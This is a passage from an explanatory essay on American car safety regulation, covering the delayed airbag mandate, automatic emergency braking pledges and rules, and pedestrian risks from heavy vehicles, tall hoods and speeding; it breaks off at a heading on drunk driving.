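Toms had opposed selling airbags as an option because he remembered Ford's 1956 campaign and feared that nobody would buy them. GM offered them as an option anyway, on large Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles from 1974 to 1976. It originally planned to build 100,000 airbag cars for the 1974 model year and a million for 1975, then cut those plans to 50,000 and 100,000, partly because the new dummy rules had arrived late. The option cost $225 on a Cadillac in the first year and $340 in the last. GM sold 10,243 airbag cars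 in all before ending the option.

The company cited these sales as evidence that customers did not want airbags. It also telephoned 475 people who had bought full-size 1975 Oldsmobiles. About two-thirds had some awareness of the option, but only 11 percent had considered it and 3 percent had bought it. One percent said they would have a great deal of interest in airbags at $300, and about 33 percent said so at $100.

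The second figure complicates GM's conclusion, since $100 was roughly what the government expected mass-produced airbags to cost. GM was selling small numbers at a high price, and said it still lost $250 on each set. Few people would buy airbags until the price fell, and the price would not fall until carmakers built them in large numbers. However, the 33 percent may overstate real demand, because people can tell a pollster they are interested in airbags without having to buy them.

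GM did not try very hard to sell airbags either. A Wall Street Journal reporter who wanted one in 1976 met resistance, and the paper found that dealers often talked customers out of it. Cole, who had retired by then, said that a carmaker has to create a desire for an option like this, and that GM had not. His successor as president, E.M. Estes, admitted in 1979 that the company "didn't really push" airbags. National Analysts, a research firm that NHTSA hired to review the episode, instead blamed unenthusiastic dealers and customers' worries about the device, and found no lack of commitment at GM. The 1973 oil embargo had also cut sales of the large cars that offered the option.

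Opinion polls could support either side. Chrysler showed 270 couples in Kansas City a list that gave many disadvantages of airbags but few of seat belts, and 84 percent preferred belts. GM had interviewed 630 recent buyers near Chicago in 1971 and found that about half preferred airbags, even after hearing the price. Chrysler published its survey, but GM did not release its own for years. The 10,243 sales are better evidence than any poll, but they measure demand for an expensive, little-known option on cars that were going out of fashion.

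### Withdrawal, a Supreme Court case and a compromise

William Coleman, the transportation secretary under President Ford, believed airbags would save 12,000 lives a year. But he concluded from these sales that the public would reject them and that Congress would then overturn any rule requiring them, as it had with the interlock. So in December 1976, instead of requiring airbags, he announced a large trial to win drivers over. Ford Motor Company agreed to make 140,000 cars with airbags and GM agreed to build capacity for 300,000, at a price of about $50 for a driver's airbag and $100 for the full front seat. Either company could pull out if the government went back to writing a rule.

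Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, mandated passive restraints within months. He argued that people had hated the interlock because it forced them to act, whereas passive restraints would work without any action. His 1977 rule, which never took effect, gave carmakers at least four years to prepare, and Ford dropped out of the trial. Drivers therefore lost a chance to see several hundred thousand airbag cars on the road by 1981.

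When the rule was due to start, American carmakers were losing money and President Reagan had promised them relief from regulation. In 1977 NHTSA had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to comply by putting automatic belts in about 99 percent, mostly the kind that owners could unhook. NHTSA argued that many owners would unhook them, that it could no longer predict a significant safety benefit, and that the cost was therefore unjustified. It withdrew the rule in October 1981.

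The insurer State Farm sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. Even if the type of automatic protection carmakers had chosen might not work, the agency could have required airbags, and it had not explained why it never considered doing so.

Five justices also faulted NHTSA's reasoning about belts. A driver has to make an effort to fasten an ordinary belt, but an automatic belt stays in use unless someone unhooks it. NHTSA had given no good reason to assume that people would treat the two alike. The Court told the agency to reconsider and give adequate reasons for whatever it decided, but did not order it to require airbags.

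The decision fell to Elizabeth Dole, who had become transportation secretary that year. Her July 1984 rule required automatic protection in 10 percent of each company's cars in the 1987 model year, rising to all of them in 1990. During the phase-in, a car with a driver's airbag counted as one and a half cars, which gave companies a reason to try airbags. The requirement would lapse if enough states passed belt-use laws. The rule led many states to pass them, but too many of the laws fell short of the federal conditions, so the requirement stayed.

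### Why buyers changed their minds

Iacocca, who had complained to Nixon about airbags, was running Chrysler when it made a driver's airbag standard on six models in 1988. The company soon extended this to all the cars it built in the United States, and its advertisements featured people whom airbags had saved. In March 1990 two of its 1989 LeBarons collided on a Virginia hilltop at a combined speed of 70 miles an hour. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* recounts that this was the first recorded crash in which airbags protected both drivers. Only one driver was wearing a belt, but both walked away with minor injuries.

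By 1992 more than half of new cars had at least one airbag. The law still allowed automatic belts, but in Albaum's view buyers thought airbags were safer. When the law began to require airbags in the 1998 model year, almost every new car already had them.

Mannering and Winston traced this growing demand to news of real crashes, and judged the airbag market to be a case of market efficiency rather than market failure. On this reading, it was reasonable for people to wait in the 1970s, because few of them had any evidence that airbags worked. The poor sales of that decade need not mean that people undervalued their own safety.

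This explanation fits the 1990s well, but it leaves open how the evidence would have reached buyers without a rule. The first people to buy an unfamiliar device take a chance on it, and everyone else can learn from their crashes without taking that risk. A market may therefore produce too little early experience. The federal rule provided some by pushing carmakers towards either airbags or automatic belts from the 1987 model year.

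Experience in other countries partly shows how many cars would have had airbags if no rule had required them. Albaum writes that after good results in the United States, airbags spread quickly in Canada, Australia and much of Europe through customer demand rather than regulation. That suggests the American rule had little effect on how many cars eventually had airbags. It probably had more effect on how soon they had them, because foreign buyers were relying on experience from a country that had a rule.

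### How well airbags work

The benefit of airbags is hard to measure because the main federal database covers virtually every American crash in which someone died, but no others. If an airbag saves the only person who would have died, the crash is not recorded there. Levitt and Porter (1999), in *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness*, avoided this problem by looking only at two-vehicle crashes in which someone in the other vehicle died. These crashes are recorded whether or not the occupant being studied survives.

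The sample contained about 20,000 front-seat occupants in crashes between 1994 and 1997. Airbags reduced the risk of death by about 16 percent in direct frontal crashes and by about 9 percent in all crashes. Seat belts reduced it by about 60 percent.

NHTSA had put the benefit of airbags in direct frontal crashes at 31 percent. Researchers usually compared frontal deaths with other deaths, in cars with and without airbags. Airbags are designed for frontal crashes, so a lower proportion of frontal deaths in airbag cars seemed to show how many lives they had saved. But careful drivers were more likely to have airbags, and they also have fewer frontal crashes, because they are hit by other drivers more often than they hit someone else. The usual method therefore credited airbags with some of the effect of careful driving. When Levitt and Porter applied it to the crashes in their own data, it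 gave 42 percent. Their own estimates are lower and more believable because they avoid this bias, although they may not carry over to single-car crashes.

They then converted these percentages into lives. If airbags prevent a share *r* of the deaths that would otherwise occur, the remaining 1 − *r* still happen. The number of lives saved is therefore the number of deaths among people with airbags multiplied by *r*/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.16, every 84 such deaths imply 16 lives saved. They estimated that airbags saved 623 people in 1997, when many older cars still lacked them, and that belts saved about 15,000.

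Airbags in every vehicle would save about 2,500 lives a year. At an annual cost of $4 billion, that is $1.6 million per life saved. In the published version of the paper, Levitt and Porter (2001) raised this figure to $1.8 million, compared with $30,000 for seat belts.

In the working paper they concluded that airbags were not a particularly effective investment in public health. But airbags can be worth their cost even though they look expensive next to belts. Even if doubled for inflation since then, the $1.8 million is far below the $14.2 million at which the Department of Transportation now values a statistical life, and it leaves out the injuries that airbags prevent.

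Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) pose a more serious challenge in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*. They studied individual drivers and found that safety-conscious people were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, but that these devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the added safety to make quicker trips. Economists call it offsetting behaviour when people take more risks because they feel better protected. Levitt and Porter could not have detected an increase in crashes, because they measured survival only after a crash had happened. However, the lack of a significant effect in the 2006 study does not prove that the devices had no effect.

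### Children and small adults

GM's warning about children came true in the 1990s, as passenger airbags became common. Some bags killed children in low-speed crashes that would otherwise have done little harm. In a rear-facing seat, a baby's head was within inches of the dashboard, and an unbelted child could slide forward into the path of the bag when the driver braked. Short adults who sat close to the steering wheel were also in danger. By NHTSA's count, inflating airbags killed more than 290 people between 1990 and 2008.

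The passive restraint rule had made this more likely. It required a car to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, and a bag has to inflate early and hard to stop a dummy that size. This made sense when four in five people did not wear belts. By the mid-1990s most did, and a gentler bag would have been enough for them, but carmakers still needed the powerful one to pass the test.

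Supporters of the rule had also been too easily reassured. In 1975 IIHS observed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping malls and found 123, nearly 3 percent, in positions where an airbag would strike them early in its inflation. IIHS used the survey to question how much the danger mattered, although the rule would eventually put airbags in front of millions of children. Carmakers had identified the risk in 1969, but they also later sold airbags that could kill a child.

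NHTSA changed the test in 1997, and most carmakers fitted less forceful bags to their 1998 models. Carmakers, insurers and safety groups jointly urged parents to put children in the back seat. In 2000, another rule added tests with dummies of children and a small woman, which led to systems that inflate the bag more gently or not at all when a small person is in the seat. Nearly 90 percent of the deaths in NHTSA's count were in vehicles built before 1998. The redesign largely solved the problem, but only after carmakers had spent several years building cars to meet the original test.

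### What the delay cost

In 1976 Ralph Nader told Coleman that further delay would condemn hundreds of thousands of people to death or serious injury. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst write more cautiously that the airbag case shows that deferring to the industry's priorities and timetable "may well have cost lives". They make this point about NHTSA's later habit of requiring only technology already in wide use.

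Each year of delay puts one more model year of cars on the road without airbags for as long as those cars last. By a rough estimate, if the number of cars is stable, the additional deaths from each year of delay about equal the number of lives that airbags in every car would save in one year. The delay was about ten years, since the 1977 rule would have taken full effect between 1981 and 1983, and half of new cars had an airbag by 1992.

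In December 1974 NHTSA estimated that airbags with lap belts would save 8,900 more lives per model year than the existing belts. By that estimate, ten years of delay led to about 89,000 preventable deaths. Using Levitt and Porter's estimate of 2,500 lives a year, the total is about 25,000. The lower number is based on better evidence, because NHTSA was working from crash tests and a handful of real accidents. It may be somewhat too low for the 1980s, when fewer people wore belts and airbags could have prevented more deaths.

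Both numbers assume that carmakers would have met the 1977 rule with airbags, but by 1981 almost none of them planned to. Arnould and Grabowski's cost-benefit analysis had favoured automatic belts over airbags. Automatic belts could also have saved many lives if owners had left them fastened, but nobody knew how many would unhook them. Early airbags in every car would also have killed more children in the 1980s, when fewer children wore seat belts. If the 1977 rule had survived, carmakers would have had less reason to lobby for the belt-use laws that began to pass in 1984.

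## Automatic emergency braking: ratings, a voluntary pledge and a rule

By 2022 about 90 percent of new cars and light trucks in the United States had automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car by itself when a crash is imminent, although no federal rule required it. Twenty carmakers had promised in 2016 to fit it, and the organisations that rate cars for safety were testing it. The government issued its first rule on the technology in 2024. The rule requires much better braking than the carmakers had promised, and they sued to stop it.

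Automatic emergency braking usually uses a camera, radar or both to track the road ahead. A computer continuously estimates the distance to any vehicle or person in front and how fast the car is approaching them. If a collision looks likely, the car alerts the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it adds force. At 60 mph, a driver who glances at a phone for two seconds travels 176 feet, more than half the length of a football field.

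Automatic braking is passive protection, like an airbag, but it can prevent a crash, so it also protects people outside the car. NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, reports nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, which killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000. Motor vehicles also killed 6,272 pedestrians that year, up from 4,302 in 2010.

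Buyers have good reason to pay for a system that avoids rear-end crashes, which damage their cars, raise their insurance premiums and can injure them. A crash with a pedestrian rarely injures the driver, so braking for pedestrians is a better test of whether the market will protect strangers without a rule.

### The 2016 pledge

NHTSA and IIHS brokered the pledge in March 2016 with companies that made more than 99 percent of the country's light vehicles. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), each company would fit automatic braking to at least 95 percent of its vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded and 2026 for all those up to 10,000 pounds, including large pickups and vans. NHTSA gives the first deadline as September 1, 2022, probably because the 2023 production year began then.

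The pledge required only modest braking. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approached its target at 25 mph and hit it at 15 would pass. That reduction still helps, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so the car would hit with 36 percent of the energy it had at 25 mph. But NHTSA points out that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph. The pledge also did not cover braking for pedestrians.

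On December 2, 2026, IIHS reported that the companies had met the final target. All 20 had met the target for lighter vehicles several years before. Only five of them sell vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds in the United States, and Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, was the last to finish. It fitted automatic braking to every such vehicle it built in the year to August 2026. The 95 percent target applied to all of a company's vehicles together, so a company could have met it while leaving many of its heaviest trucks unequipped, even though these pose the greatest danger to other road users.

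In 1966 a Senate committee had judged voluntary safety standards largely a failure, but this time carmakers kept their promise. It helped that the technology already existed, that the target was a percentage outsiders could check, and that almost every competitor had signed. The low standard also made the promise cheaper to keep.

The pledge's effect is hard to isolate because carmakers had other reasons to fit automatic braking. Ratings rewarded it, and in November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require it. Two earlier technologies offer a rough comparison. Electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid, and rear-view cameras each reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while the government's ratings programme covered them. Automatic braking, which had both ratings and a pledge, reached about 90 percent. The pledge may explain some of that difference, but the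 technologies also differed in price and appeal.

### How ratings work

NHTSA set up its ratings programme, the New Car Assessment Program, in 1978. The programme began with frontal crash tests and later added side impacts and rollovers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), the agency gives each tested model up to five stars, which appear on the window sticker that every new car must carry. A car with a poor rating can still go on sale as long as it meets the federal standards.

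The programme has covered automatic braking since the 2018 model year. In one test, a car going 45 mph comes up behind another going 20 mph and must slow by a set amount without the driver's help. By the 2022 model year, about 90 percent of new vehicles had some form of automatic braking and about 65 percent met the programme's braking tests, so roughly one new vehicle in four had a system that did not meet them.

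IIHS runs its own tests and can make them harder without a federal rulemaking. It introduced a pedestrian braking test in 2019 and later added a nighttime version. The pledge had used the 12 and 25 mph runs from IIHS's original car-to-car test. In 2024 IIHS replaced that test with one that is run at higher speeds and uses a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets as well as a car.

Carmakers' systems improved quickly in IIHS tests at 43.5 mph. The share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run rose from 10 percent in the 2023 model year to 56 percent in 2024. These figures are from NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency's reply to carmakers' objections to its rule. The timing suggests that carmakers were responding to the harder test, but one year's results are not enough to rule out that the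 improvements were already under way or that carmakers were preparing for the federal rule NHTSA had proposed in 2023.

This is evidence that ratings change car designs, but they could do that without changing what people buy. The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, an essay by the law professor Kevin Frazier, argues that IIHS made safety a competitive advantage because customers who saw its results demanded safer cars. Frazier wants a similar testing body for AI and other new technologies. His essay relies on history rather than sales data, and a carmaker might improve a car to avoid bad publicity even if few buyers read the scores. The spread of automatic braking doesn't show whether buyers demanded it either, because they have no choice when a carmaker fits it to every car.

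The value of ratings also depends on how well the tests predict performance on real roads. Palao warns in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems that do well under ideal test conditions do not always perform consistently in traffic. Euro NCAP, the European ratings programme, is trying to make its tests more varied for this reason.

Carmakers had fitted pedestrian braking to 92 percent of their vehicles by the 2023 model year, according to Collision Repair Mag, compared with 94 percent for automatic braking in general. The government's ratings did not yet cover pedestrian braking, although IIHS's did. NHTSA doubted that ratings would spread it as quickly as other features, because it protects people outside the car. Shared equipment probably helps to explain why it was nearly as common as automatic braking in general. Once a carmaker has paid for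 sensors and a computer that can brake for cars, making them brake for people too may cost little, so it matters less whether buyers would pay extra to protect strangers.

NHTSA decided in December 2024 to add pedestrian braking to its ratings from the 2026 model year, but later postponed the change by a year (NHTSA, 2025). CollisionWeek's *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA’s New ADAS Pass/Fail Tests* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Tesla became the first car to pass the four new tests, which include one for pedestrian braking.

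### Results on the road

The best evidence on how well these systems work comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which NHTSA and a group of carmakers formed in 2018. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the Department of Transportation pays for the research and the nonprofit MITRE analyses the data. The partners make decisions by consensus, so carmakers have a say in what PARTS studies.

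PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used equipment records from nine carmakers for 98 million vehicles. MITRE matched these records with police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023, and found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in those crashes.

The reports do not include each car's annual mileage, and a car that travels further has more chances to crash. PARTS dealt with this by comparing cars that ran into the vehicle ahead with cars that were hit from behind. Whether a car is hit from behind depends mostly on the other driver, so the number of struck cars roughly indicates how many cars of that type are on the road.

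Among vehicles with automatic braking, 115,248 struck the vehicle ahead and 364,432 were struck from behind, or about 32 striking vehicles for every 100 struck. Among vehicles without it, 467,649 struck the vehicle ahead and 618,350 were struck from behind, or about 76 for every 100. The first ratio is 58 percent lower, but newer cars tend to crash less anyway. After adjusting for model year, the driver's age, the weather and other factors, PARTS estimated that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 50 percent.

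This method could overstate the benefit if cars with automatic braking are hit from behind more often because they brake suddenly. PARTS has since estimated the benefit using the distance each vehicle travelled, which avoids this problem. The estimated reduction was 50 percent, almost the same as before.

Pedestrians and cyclists benefited much less. PARTS estimated that vehicles with pedestrian braking had 9 percent fewer frontal crashes with people on foot, on bicycles or using scooters or wheelchairs, with a confidence interval of 3 to 14 percent. That estimate depends heavily on adjustments, since the raw counts show a difference of 26 percent. IIHS had earlier estimated a reduction of 25 to 27 percent in pedestrian crashes. Even the higher estimates are about half the reduction in front-to-rear crashes.

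PARTS's later *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a similar gap for injuries. It estimated that automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55 percent. Pedestrian braking cut comparable crashes with people outside vehicles by about 8 percent, and fatal or serious ones by 10 percent, but there were too few of these crashes for a precise estimate.

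Automatic braking for other vehicles has also improved, preventing 46 percent of front-to-rear crashes in models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. PARTS found no statistically significant improvement in braking for pedestrians, but it had fewer of those crashes to study and could have missed an improvement.

The newest study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for conditions in which equipped vehicles crash unusually often. For rear-end crashes, these conditions included curved roads, wintry surfaces and older drivers. Vehicles with pedestrian braking were unusually common in crashes with people aged 15 to 19. These patterns suggest where engineers should look for weaknesses but do not measure how well the systems work. None of the studies could determine whether a driver had switched the system off.

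Automatic emergency braking also protects people in the car ahead, because a rear-end crash threatens them as well as the buyer. Pedestrians and cyclists gained least, even though nearly all new cars had equipment meant to protect them. This is partly a technical problem, since a pedestrian is smaller than a car, may step into the road without warning and is hard to see in the dark, where 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen. Carmakers may also have had less reason to work on the problem, since neither the pledge nor the government's ratings required good pedestrian braking during the years PARTS studied.

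### The 2024 rule

NHTSA wrote its rule to close these performance gaps. In tests, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must avoid a pedestrian dummy in both daylight and darkness. The system must also be able to brake at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, although NHTSA does not test for a complete stop at those speeds. In two further tests, the car must not brake hard when nothing is in its way. Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off.

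| | Required braking for vehicles | Required braking for pedestrians | New vehicles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 pledge | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | None | At least 95% of each company's vehicles |
| Government ratings | Pass several tests, some of which allow a collision at reduced speed | Tests added for the 2027 model year | About 65% met the vehicle tests in the 2022 model year |
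| 2024 rule | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph | Avoid contact in daylight and darkness | All, from September 2029 under current law |

NHTSA estimates that this performance standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. At $14.2 million per statistical life, those lives are worth about $5.1 billion. If Americans buy 16 million new vehicles a year, the lives saved alone would justify an added cost of up to about $320 per vehicle.

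Carmakers object to the level of performance the rule requires, not to automatic braking itself. *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), a press release from their main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, calls the standard "practically impossible with available technology". The Alliance prefers the European standard, which accepts a system that makes a crash less severe without always preventing it. It also warns that the American rule will frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive, and could have unsafe side effects.

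In June 2024 the Alliance petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule. Carmakers wanted, for example, to allow contact at up to about 6 mph and to let a car pass if it succeeded in five runs out of seven. They noted that only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 research had avoided a collision at every speed and in every scenario, and that even it had failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA rejected these requests in November 2024 and made only small changes. It replied that that vehicle cost less than the average new car and that its maker had not designed it to meet the rule.

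The Alliance argued that the test results could not support the rule because carmakers had designed the tested vehicles to meet only the 2016 pledge. But that also makes poor results from those vehicles weak evidence of what engineers could achieve by 2029. NHTSA can also legally require technology that carmakers have not yet fully developed, as a court confirmed in 1972 in the airbag dispute. Still, one car's success does not prove that every company can make every model comply in time.

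The Alliance sued in January 2025, a decision that Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* calls "profoundly disappointing". Three days later the Trump administration took office and ordered a review of recent rules, and in February the court agreed to suspend the case. It was still suspended in April 2026, according to the legal analysis *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

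### The proposed delay

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to comply, and small ones until September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency completes the change, although its announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment once the official notice appears.

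NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, cars had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. NHTSA says more time would let carmakers refine their systems so that drivers can trust them. It is also asking for evidence on whether the standard is practicable and on the danger of cars braking unexpectedly.

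Safety groups objected the same day. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She noted that carmakers already had more than five years to prepare and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of automatic braking. She also found it odd that the department would delay this rule while speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which use similar technology. The National Consumers League (2026) also objected.

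The 90 percent figure does not resolve NHTSA's concern, because it includes basic systems that only have to slow a car from 25 mph to 15. NHTSA's case is also incomplete, since its announcement gives no test figures and the agency had cited rapid progress two years earlier as evidence that carmakers could comply by 2029. Both accounts could be right if systems have improved quickly at moderate speeds but still struggle on fast roads and at night.

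NHTSA estimates that the rule would save 362 lives a year, so by the same rough arithmetic as for the airbag delay, waiting two more years could lead to about 720 more deaths. The number would be smaller if ratings lead carmakers to improve their systems anyway, or if many carmakers could not have met the 2029 deadline. A delay could harm pedestrians most, because most of their deaths happen in the dark, where the voluntary pledge required nothing and current systems still have trouble.

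## Protecting people outside the car: vehicle size, speeding and drunk driving

Pedestrian braking reached most new cars partly because it could use sensors that carmakers were already fitting for other reasons. Lower hoods, speed limiters and devices that stop drunk people from driving don't have that advantage. Much of their benefit goes to people other than the buyer, and the buyer may have to give up a high view of the road, a quicker trip or the certainty that the car will start.

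### Why each buyer gains from a heavier car

When two vehicles collide head-on, the heavier one changes speed less, which generally means less force on the people inside. If the vehicles lock together, each one's change in speed equals their closing speed multiplied by the other vehicle's share of the combined weight. If a 3,000-pound car and a 5,000-pound pickup collide this way at a closing speed of 60 mph, the car's speed changes by 60 × 5/8, or 37.5 mph, and the pickup's by 22.5 mph.

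The table shows the change in speed that a driver undergoes in such a crash, depending on what both people drive.

| | Other vehicle weighs 3,000 pounds | Other vehicle weighs 5,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Driver chooses 3,000 pounds | 30 mph | 37.5 mph |
| Driver chooses 5,000 pounds | 22.5 mph | 30 mph |

Whatever the other person drives, choosing the heavier vehicle reduces a driver's change in velocity in the crash by 7.5 mph. But the two drivers' changes always add up to 60 mph, so the other driver's change rises by the same amount. If everyone buys the heavier vehicle, each driver's change is 30 mph again, and they have all paid for more metal. The model leaves out crashes with trees and walls. It also ignores design features such as longer crumple zones, which can protect the people inside without hurting anyone else.

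In *Pounds That Kill* (2014), the economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer used real crashes to compare vehicles of the same weight that were struck by lighter or heavier ones. An extra 1,000 pounds in the striking vehicle raised the risk of death in the struck vehicle by 40 to 50 percent, a result supported by three separate methods. The economists estimated that the total harm drivers impose on others in crashes was $136 billion a year, equivalent to a gasoline tax of 97 cents a gallon.

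A decade earlier, the economist Michelle White estimated in *The Arms Race on American Roads* that for every fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others occurred. Crash tests don't show buyers this danger to others, because the car hits a fixed barrier instead of an occupied vehicle.

A tax on heavy vehicles suits this problem better than a ban, because a farmer who needs a heavy truck to tow a trailer would pay the tax and keep the truck. France has taxed heavy new cars since 2022.

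### Tall hoods and people on foot

Extra vehicle weight makes little difference to a pedestrian, because any car is far heavier than a person. By the same formula, a 160-pound man takes 95 percent of the total change in speed when a 3,000-pound car hits him, and 97 percent when a 5,000-pound truck does. The shape of the car's front matters more. A low hood catches an adult's legs and tips him onto the car. A tall, blunt one hits the pelvis or chest and tends to throw him forward into the road, according to a study described in Autocar's *Blunt SUVs significantly more likely to cause pedestrian deaths*.

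Tyndall (2024), in *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, matched American crash records with a public database of vehicle dimensions. After adjusting for the circumstances of the crash, he found that a 10 cm taller front end was associated with a 22 percent higher risk that the pedestrian died. He estimated that capping front-end height at 1.25 metres would prevent 509 pedestrian deaths a year.

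An IIHS study, *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* (Hu, Monfort and Cicchino, 2024), reached a similar conclusion with different data. It measured 2,958 types of vehicle from photographs and linked them to 17,897 crashes in seven states, each involving one vehicle and one pedestrian. Vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45 percent more likely to kill the person they hit than those with low, sloping hoods.

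Neither study can rule out that people drive tall vehicles differently. Both also include only crashes that happened, so they can't show whether tall vehicles crash more often because drivers can't see over the hood.

American pedestrian deaths have risen 78 percent since 2009, according to *Relevant vehicle front-end components for pedestrian laboratory testing* (2026). Carscoops' *The Average New Truck Hood Can Floor Anyone Under 5-Foot-6* (2026) describes a New York Times investigation that used crash records, vehicle dimensions and registrations to estimate how many of these deaths taller vehicles caused. It estimated 200 to 400 additional deaths a year, or about 3,000 between 2016 and 2024. That is roughly 10 percent of the recent increase, so most of the rise must have other causes.

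Part of the danger comes from a safety rule. A 2009 standard required roofs to withstand three times the vehicle's weight, and many carmakers complied by thickening the pillars beside the windshield. This protected occupants in rollovers but widened the driver's blind spots. Carscoops reports that the investigation found the Chevrolet Silverado pickup's blind zone nearly doubled over two decades, while the Ford F-150's grew by about 25 percent. A regulator that considers only the people inside the car can therefore overlook the danger to people outside it, just as a buyer can.

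### Europe requires protection and America rates it

The European Union has required new car models to pass pedestrian tests since 2005. Engineers fire dummy heads at the hood and dummy legs at the bumper, and the forces must stay below set limits. Carmakers have responded by leaving more space between the hood and the engine or fitting hoods that pop up in a crash. The United States helped write an international version, Global Technical Regulation No. 9, which NHTSA says many countries have adopted.

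The United States has not yet done so. In September 2024 NHTSA proposed a standard for head impacts that would cover pickups and large SUVs, and estimated it would save 67 lives a year. At $14.2 million per statistical life, those lives are worth about $950 million a year, enough to justify spending roughly $60 on each of 16 million new vehicles. FR Tracker (2024), a website that follows federal rules, lists one more notice in November 2024 and no final rule.

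Americans have a rating instead. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopted most of the pedestrian test methods that Euro NCAP uses. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Government Will Delay New Car Safety Rules*, carmakers asked for a delay because the agency had not published its testing procedures, and they got one. The agency announced its first results on September 18, 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, reporting that 102 models from 10 manufacturers had passed.

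A vehicle's page on the ratings website can show a pass, a fail, a pending result or "not submitted". The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the results would help consumers make informed choices, but a truck's results measure the risk to people outside the truck, not to its buyer. As with automatic braking, the rating may work mainly because carmakers dislike bad publicity.

Europe's approach has limits too. Its tests lead carmakers to build softer front ends, but they do not cap hood height or vehicle weight, so most of the incentive to buy larger vehicles remains.

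### Speed warnings that return at every start

A driver who speeds saves time, but people crossing the road bear much of the danger. Slowing from 30 to 25 mph adds two minutes to a five-mile trip. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* estimates that a pedestrian hit at 25 mph has a 32 percent risk of serious injury, compared with 50 percent at 30 mph.

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in newly approved models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The system finds the speed limit by reading road signs with a camera, looking it up on a digital map, or both. Carmakers choose whether it responds to speeding by sounding a warning, vibrating, pushing back against the driver's foot or gently reducing the power.

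The driver can override any resistance by pressing harder on the accelerator, and the law forbids carmakers from making it impossible to exceed the limit. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. So the European rule requires carmakers to install the system and have it on by default, but lets drivers reject it one trip at a time.

The best evidence on how drivers respond comes from British trials that began well before the mandate. Volunteers drove for months in cars that held their speed to the limit unless they overrode the system. Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten reported in 2012, in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver?*, that the system cut excessive speeding. But drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was most needed, and the drivers who stood to gain the most safety overrode it most often. An easy override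 removes much of the protection for people outside the car, because the drivers most likely to hurt someone are the ones who use it.

With James Tate, the same researchers projected the effects over sixty years and estimated that the benefits would be 3.4 to 7.4 times the costs. The results were much better if the authorities drove adoption than if they left it to the market. These forecasts may be too favourable for the current European rule, because carmakers can comply with a beep, which is easier to ignore than a pedal that pushes back.

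Crash statistics cannot yet settle the matter. Most cars on European roads predate the requirement, and the cars that have the system also tend to have newer brakes and sensors. A fair test would also have to account for how often drivers switch it off.

California Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have required new cars to warn drivers who exceeded the speed limit by more than 10 mph. He objected that vehicle standards were a federal matter. The Hawaii Senate's *S.B. No. 2646* (2026) would require a speed-assistance system in new cars from the 2030 model year, but drivers could disable it completely. Virginia passed a narrower law in 2025 that lets courts order speed limiters for people convicted of extreme speeding.

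### The 2021 law on drunk driving

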